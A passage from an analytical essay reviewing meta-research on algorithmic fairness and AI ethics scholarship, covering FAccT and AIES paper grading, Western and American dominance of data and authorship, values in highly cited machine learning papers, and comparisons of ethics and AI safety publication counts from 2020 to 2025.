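The other paper, by Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani, modelled the later effects of affirmative action in college admissions. They said they had not tried to account for the historical forces behind present inequality. Birhane and colleagues called this "historyless" and thought people were likely to use such work to support racism, but they did not point to anyone who had. Stating what a model omits is also close to what Cooper had asked researchers to do. Still, the objection has some force, because one purpose of affirmative action is to remedy past discrimination,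 and a model without that history cannot show whether the policy is achieving that purpose.

Two people independently graded 91 per cent of the papers, and they nearly always agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.9 on all three scales. The annotators therefore applied their guidelines consistently, though people with other values might not accept the guidelines, which the team had written together. The team was open about its own position, and argued before presenting any results that research challenging existing power was the most promising kind.

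Few papers were graded "inadequate", so that grade hardly affects the overall trends. Annotators can also see that a paper never mentions unequal effects whatever their politics, though their values matter more when they decide what is wrong with it. The team regarded abstraction as a weakness, but a theorist could reply that a proof about every possible risk score is useful because it isn't limited to one county.

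### Who does the research, and about whom

These papers named groups by race and gender far more often than by any other characteristic. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) found the same pattern in a wider collection of 1,570 papers on algorithmic discrimination, drawn from FAccT, AIES and two databases of computer science and legal research. It found only eight papers on disability in fifteen years.

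Fairness methods designed for race and gender do not transfer easily to disability, because disabled people differ so much from one another. A job applicant with poor sight may need more time for an online test, while one who has had cancer may lose points for a gap in her CV. A program could treat disabled applicants well on average and still be unfair to either of them.

Lenders and Oloo worked from titles and abstracts, and counted a group only if it was a special focus of the paper. A paper that only tested a new method for differences between men and women did not count. By this strict standard, about 10 per cent of papers focused on a particular group in 2023, up from between 2 and 6 per cent in 2017 to 2019. The share of papers about a particular field, such as health or employment, grew from 12 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2023. *Algorithmic Fairness over the Years*, a workshop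 paper by Oloo and Lenders (2025), presents part of the same data, so it is not independent support for these figures.

They also noted any place named in a title or abstract. The United States came up 82 times, Europe 60 times, India seven times and Africa as a whole three times. There were 224 mentions in total, so at least 86 per cent of the papers named no place in either.

A method can contain assumptions from a particular country without naming it. When the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-level exams, a British algorithm predicted their grades, including those of students in Bangladesh. It relied partly on mock exams, which Bangladeshi schools don't usually hold, so students had to take hastily arranged tests. It also used each school's past results, but many schools there had no digital records, so the algorithm gave them an international average lower than their real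 results.

The people in the data are mostly American too. In *WEIRD FAccTs* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people from known countries. Of these, 84 per cent used data only about people from Western countries, and 63 per cent only about people from the United States. By comparison, 76 per cent of research at CHI and 37 per cent at ICWSM, a conference on social media, was exclusively Western, according to figures cited in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026).

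One likely reason is the reuse of old datasets, since 90 of the 128 papers used only existing data. Adult appeared in 23 papers, COMPAS in 21 and German Credit in 13. Papers whose authors had collected their own data seemed slightly less Western, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Septiandri and colleagues calculated that 94 per cent of all the participants were American. That figure counts people again each time a paper reuses their data, so it is a better measure of how much researchers rely on American data than of how many different Americans they study.

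*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015. Of these, 48.7 per cent had first authors in the United States. China came second with 51 papers, or 7 per cent, and India had 20. The American share was highest, at 58.3 per cent, in general work on fairness, which supplies definitions and tests for more specialised research on subjects such as health care. An American idea of discrimination can therefore spread to papers by people who have never worked in the United States.

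The sample probably exaggerates this dominance. Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases, added FAccT's proceedings and followed citations, which tend to lead to well-known work. They acknowledged that they could not fully distinguish a shortage of research elsewhere from poor coverage of it, but doubted that a broader search would reverse the pattern.

In a 2021 AIES poster, *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, Acuna and Liang compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten mainstream computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. The United States accounted for 74 per cent of authorships at the ethics conferences and 42 per cent at the others. China had 19 per cent of authorships at the mainstream conferences but only eight authorships at FAccT and AIES. Both ethics conferences began in the United States, and much of their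 early work concerned American courts and discrimination law, which may partly explain the difference.

Men made up 68 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences, compared with 79 per cent at the other conferences. The share of black authors was about 3 per cent at both. These figures come from a program that guessed gender and race from authors' names, which are a poor guide to race, especially for black Americans with common English surnames. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a separate year-long study of people of colour at three AI ethics conferences, Tafesse reports that these scholars did much to set the field's agenda but remained underrepresented at its meetings.

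### How the two conferences changed

The improvement that Birhane and colleagues reported looks different when the two conferences are separated. The figures are percentages of each conference's papers.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES, agnostic | 70 | 61 | 39 | 34 |
| FAccT, agnostic | 12 | 32 | 28 | 22 |
| AIES, concrete | 38 | 51 | 32 | 64 |
| FAccT, concrete | 56 | 49 | 68 | 54 |

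The share of papers that did not mention unequal effects fell most at AIES, from a majority at first to a third by 2021. At FAccT the share rose between 2018 and 2019, but this means little because the 2018 figure represents just two of sixteen papers. From 2019 onwards it fell at FAccT too, but by much less.

The conferences' relative sizes also affected the combined figure. AIES supplied more than four-fifths of the papers in 2018 and little more than half in 2021. Even if each conference had kept its 2018 rate, the combined agnostic share would have fallen from 61 to about 44 per cent because FAccT had grown. The evidence that papers became more concrete is weaker. FAccT's share of concrete papers rose and fell without a clear trend, and AIES's was lower in 2020 than in 2018, then doubled in a year.

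FAccT changed more in the kinds of scholarship it published. Law, social science and ethics became more prominent in the topic model between 2018 and 2021, and accountability rose every year. This fits the organisers' decisions to add tracks for these subjects and later to welcome papers that questioned the conference's own ideas. Fairness in machine learning remained the largest theme.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) covered 164 papers from FAccT, AIES and two conferences on how people use computers, and put 94 under governance and 71 under fairness. Laufer and colleagues had found little on regulation. The results may differ because the review drew on other conferences and "governance" can also include a company's internal rules, so they do not show that researchers suddenly turned to regulation.

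There is less evidence about the years since 2021. FAccT and AIES had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), so Birhane and colleagues had graded fewer than a third of that number. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, used software to compare paper titles at several conferences and found that FAccT's average position moved very little from year to year. The range of subjects may still have widened, since that would not necessarily move the average.

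The wider field became more varied. In the collection by Lenders and Oloo, the share of papers about classification, the sorting of people or things into categories, fell from 64 per cent in 2018 to 46 per cent in 2023. Computer scientists began to examine more kinds of program, while lawyers still wrote almost entirely about classification or AI in general. Only 13 of the 1,570 papers dealt with generative AI. First authors from Africa, Asia and Latin America became more common, starting from about 5 per cent. Acuna and Liang found, however, that the mix of authors' countries at FAccT and AIES became less diverse between 2018 and 2020.

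## Whether mainstream machine learning research changed

Evidence on whether mainstream research changed has to come from mainstream conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ACL. People who publish at FAccT and AIES have already chosen to study ethics, so their papers cannot show whether other researchers changed course.

### Counts, shares and aims

The number of fairness papers at the large conferences could have grown eightfold between 2017 and 2025 without their share of all papers rising. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts the main papers at five of these conferences and finds that the total rose about eightfold over that period, from 2,445 to 19,800. If 50 fairness papers had appeared at those five conferences in 2017 and 400 in 2025, they would have made up about 2 per cent of the total in both years.

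A topic's share of papers corrects for the growth of the field, but it also depends on how much other topics grow. At the same five conferences, papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, almost a fifth of the total. Growth this fast tends to reduce other topics' shares, even if as many people work on them as before.

Neither number measures what researchers are trying to achieve. A count by topic would include a paper by someone who chose fairness because it is popular and treated it as one more optimisation problem with a constraint. It would miss a speech recogniser built by someone who took care that it worked equally well for people with different accents but never mentioned fairness in the abstract, although that person may care more about fairness.

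The largest count of papers at these conferences may also miss the steepest part of the rise, because it begins in 2020, when work on fairness had already grown a good deal. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth wrote of an "unprecedented explosion in interest" among academics within two years, but gave no annual figures.

### What the most-cited papers valued

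For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the field's aims by reading the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these reflect what the field admires and influence later research. Abeba Birhane also led the study that graded papers from FAccT and AIES.

The six researchers read every sentence of each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 in all, and noted each quality that the authors presented as desirable. When authors claimed that a method outperformed others, for instance, the researchers recorded the value "performance". They started with a short list of ethical principles from earlier work, tried it on ten papers, and added a value whenever a sentence expressed one that wasn't on the list. They found 59 values in the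 papers.

Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the researchers had looked for these from the start.

They also recorded how each paper justified its project. Sixty-eight of the hundred mentioned no social need, and another 17 named one without explaining how the work would help. Eleven explained the connection to some extent, and four did so rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm, one mentioned it in passing, and the other 98 did not mention it, including some on swapping faces in images and identifying people in photographs.

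Two people independently annotated 40 per cent of the papers. Their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate (kappa 0.45). Agreement was higher on social need (0.60) and highest on harm (0.79), so the result on harm, which is the most striking, is also the most reliable.

Birhane and colleagues also argued that the leading values favour those who already have power. For example, authors usually measured performance as the average over all cases, which can hide failures on small groups, as "Gender Shades" had shown. They praised efficiency mainly because it let them build larger models, and none gave evidence that it could help people with few resources. The argument about efficiency is less convincing, because a faster algorithm helps a student with one graphics card even if its inventors don't mention that benefit.

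The four years of papers also show how quickly companies became involved in the most influential work. The table gives percentages of the papers from each period. A paper has a tie to a company if it has an author who works for the company or received funding from it, and "Big Tech" means the largest firms, such as Google and Microsoft.

| | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Author at any company | 24 | 55 |
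| Author at a Big Tech firm | 13 | 47 |
| Any tie to a company | 45 | 79 |
| Any tie to a Big Tech firm | 21 | 66 |

Much-cited papers were more likely than ordinary ones to have company authors. An automated count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found company authors on 30 per cent of all ICML papers and 35 per cent of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. Yet 81 per cent of the much-cited papers from 2018/19 still had a university tie, and at least three in five must have had ties to both a university and a company.

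The study does not establish that companies gave the field its values. Birhane and colleagues reported the values for all four years together, so their figures do not show whether authors cared more about performance, or less about society, as company ties grew. The most-cited papers are also unusual in that many present general tools that thousands of others can use, and someone who invents a better optimisation method may have no particular use in mind.

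The papers are still a useful baseline, since all of them came out before NeurIPS required authors to discuss the effects of their work. The later ones appeared after the COMPAS dispute, when FAT/ML had been meeting for several years. Only two papers in the whole set mentioned harm, so the most admired research of 2018 and 2019 had hardly responded to the debate.

### Ethics and safety papers since 2020

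The most complete figures for the years after that baseline come from Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. They examined 69,290 papers from seven mainstream conferences and from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. They compared the number of papers on ethical issues such as discrimination, privacy and accountability with the number on AI safety. Safety here meant research that tries to keep highly capable AI systems from escaping human control, pursuing the wrong aims or helping people cause catastrophes.

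| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics and safety together | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) |

Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but most of that increase came from the growth of the conferences. If ethics had kept the same share of papers, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025, about 290 fewer than there were. Silva and Oduro describe the share as staying between 5 and 7 per cent, which is right if one rounds the first figure up.

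Safety grew much faster, mostly at the end of the period. There were 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics. Ethics still had a larger share of papers at these conferences in 2025 than in 2020, so safety did not grow by shrinking ethics. Silva and Oduro's claim that safety has overshadowed ethics may still be true in politics.

These totals include the three ethics venues. At the seven mainstream conferences alone, ethics accounted for 836 papers in 2025, or 4.2 per cent, and safety for 1,255, or 6.4 per cent. In 2020, FAT* and AIES published 138 papers, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers must have appeared at mainstream conferences, or 2.6 per cent of the 6,808 papers there. Over the whole period, about 85 per cent of papers at the ethics venues counted as ethics. If the same rate held in 2020, the mainstream share was about 3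 per cent.

So the mainstream share probably rose by about two-fifths in five years, a rise only partly visible in the combined figures. It did not rise steadily, since Silva and Oduro report that ethics fell to 4.2 per cent at these conferences. The ethics venues' share of all ethics papers fell from 40 per cent in 2020–22 to 32 per cent in 2023–25. Researchers had not withdrawn to their own conferences, contrary to what people who worried about FAccT becoming isolated might have expected.

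### How the labels work

Silva and Oduro had their language model sort papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. They told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a later step could remove papers but not restore them. The model selected 8,374 papers. A related model with longer instructions then judged how central the concern was to each one. This step removed papers that treated ethics or safety as a side note, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

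As a check, a model from another family repeated both steps on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to select a paper, but only 85 per cent of the time on whether its concern was central. The second figure overstates their agreement, because most selected papers passed that test and two models would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.46. One author then used titles and abstracts to judge 131 disagreements on these and other labels, and sided with the original label in 73 per cent of them. Reviewing disagreements cannot catch papers that both models got wrong, and the author was not an independent judge.

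Such errors make any single figure uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced the trends, because the model would have had to make more mistakes in the same direction each year. The papers selected in the first step also follow the same pattern as those that remained after the second.

A more serious difficulty is that "ethics" includes privacy, which computer scientists had worked on long before the normative turn, for example in differential privacy. Fairness and discrimination made up 42 per cent of the ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance 23 per cent, but at NeurIPS and ICML almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy. A typical one might describe how several hospitals can train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records. The rise of "ethics" at these two conferences is therefore weaker evidence of interest in fairness than it seems. At FAccT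 and AIES, by contrast, many ethics papers were about governance, participation and accountability, topics that rarely appear at the machine learning conferences.

The definition of safety affects the results even more. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition, which includes most work on making models robust and explaining their decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords, then had a language model discard those about other subjects. This step was necessary because, in a test on papers with known subjects, the ethics keywords alone wrongly selected 56 per cent of the unrelated ones.

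Silva and Oduro compared the 4,317 papers they could match between the two studies. Their model classified 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27 per cent of the safety papers as safety. It classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Under the broader definition, safety and ethics were almost the same size over the whole period, with 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and another 609 matched keywords for both. Safety's rise from almost nothing therefore depends on the narrow definition.

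One of Silva and Oduro's rules also makes the safety category grow faster. They count a paper as reliability if it shows that changing a few pixels can fool an image classifier, but as safety if it shows that an odd phrase can fool a chatbot. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of their papers would have started to count as safety even though they were doing much the same kind of work.

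Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. They are open about arguing a case, which draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. She held that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as representative of all human beings, and they argue that AI safety repeats this mistake by ignoring racism against black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the abstract. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because their classification rules count papers on bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treat bias mainly as a safety problem. They therefore also recorded the words used for racial harm in papers of every class, and found safety vocabulary in only three of the 254 papers focused on race.

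Their argument has little effect on the figures for ethics, since the two studies mostly agree on which papers belong there.

### Fairness theory in decline

Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, found that the number of papers on fairness theory had declined in their database of 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. They grouped the papers into topics by the similarity of their abstracts and compared the number on each topic in 2022–24 with the number in 2019–21. The ratio of later to earlier papers was 0.58 for fairness theory, the second-lowest of any topic, and 2.70 for image generation with diffusion models, the fastest-growing topic.

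The ratio of 0.58 describes a sample, so it may overstate the decline in papers on fairness theory. The machine learning papers came only from NeurIPS, and the team aimed for about 1,500 a year, however many the conference accepted. Khanbayov and Kurban count 5,660 accepted NeurIPS papers in 2019–21 and 9,940 in 2022–24, or 1.76 times as many. If the sample contained similar numbers from both periods, the ratio for the full proceedings would be about 0.58 × 1.76, or 1.02. NeurIPS may therefore have published about as many papers on fairness theory as before, even though it had become much larger.

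The label "fairness theory" is also somewhat imprecise. Muntakim and colleagues identified each topic by its most typical paper, which here was about fitting a model under a fairness requirement. A study of how chatbots stereotype Muslims would probably be grouped with other work on language models instead. The five topics with the lowest ratios all belonged to older branches of machine learning, such as methods for training very deep networks. The decline may therefore have more to do with the kind of model than with fairness.

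Silva and Oduro's figures on race support this explanation. They found one race-focused paper on language models or other generative systems in 2020 and about 37 in 2025, more than half of that year's total. Some researchers had evidently continued to study race but in newer technology, as one would expect when the programs people use every day had changed too. Lenders and Oloo had seen the start of the same move away from classification by 2023.

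### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched lists of authors for overlap between safety and fairness researchers, which one might expect if safety had taken over the concerns of fairness researchers. They called authors "pure" if all their papers matched keywords from only one of the two subjects, and "mixed" otherwise. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one subject, compared with the roughly half expected if the pure authors had chosen partners without regard to subject.

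The result appears to cover only collaborations between pure authors, which makes it less dramatic than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and the three percentages fit together exactly on that assumption. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent were mixed. It might be fairer to say that about half of the regular authors published on both subjects, and that the rest mostly worked with others in their own field. However, some authors may have been classed as mixed because of the vocabulary they used, since "AI transparency" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one.

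Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. (Their abstract refers to 5 per cent of papers, but the table counts authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, so this result is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

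In their data, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each camp and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. The ethics researchers at these conferences were thus slightly further from one another than from the safety researchers. This suggests many small groups rather than one close community, which is consistent with the range of work labelled ethics, from hospital privacy to racist chatbots.

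Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers and engineers reply that demands for "justice" are often too vague to build into a model. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* lists four ways the camps can deal with these tensions: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Co-authorship can reveal bridging, but it cannot distinguish confrontation from disengagement.

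Roytburg and Miller's data do not show whether anyone moved from fairness to safety. They gave each author one label for all six years, so a person who switched subjects in 2023 looks the same as one who worked on both throughout. Tracking authors year by year would help, as would complete data. Their chart shows safety and ethics papers together rising from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, then dropping to 1,275 in 2025 only because that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers were missing.

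### A subfield, a stalled turn or a new name

Ethics and safety papers together rose from one paper in twenty to one in eight, which gives some support to the idea that researchers now pursue fairness under the name of safety. But only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract. Even if all of these were about fairness, counting them as ethics papers would increase the ethics total by only 6 per cent. The largest safety topic, with a third of the papers, was interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and only 2 per cent of those abstracts mention such harm.

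This test is strict, because Silva and Oduro did not count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general. A paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon is meant to protect people and deals with what a program ought to do, which is a normative question. But the normative turn began with a different question, about who gets a loan or goes to jail.

The flat overall share, the recent slip at mainstream conferences and the decline in fairness theory support the view that the turn has stalled. Subjects that take over the mainstream grow much faster. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025, and ethics had no comparable growth after 2020. Still, many new people must take up a subject for it to keep a steady share of a field that nearly triples in size, and the share of a passing fashion would have fallen.

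The evidence fits the view that ethics became a lasting subfield better than the view that the normative turn stalled. Roughly one in twenty-four papers at the mainstream conferences is about ethics, two-thirds of all ethics papers in the six years appeared there, and researchers have extended the subject to new kinds of model. But one would also expect a subfield if most other researchers went on as before, since the typical NeurIPS author can leave fairness to the specialists.

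These authors could also have come to consider fairness routinely without making it their topic, and the large counts would mostly miss this. After their first step selected papers as ethics, Silva and Oduro removed 976 of them because the concern was only a side note, and they could not see anything that authors wrote outside the abstract. Such writing certainly increased after 2019. A third of NeurIPS papers discussed their social effects in 2021, when the checklist included a question about them, while almost none of the much-cited papers from before the rule had mentioned harm. Reading the most-cited papers of 2024 and 2025 as closely as Birhane and colleagues read the earlier ones could show whether the authors also chose different projects.
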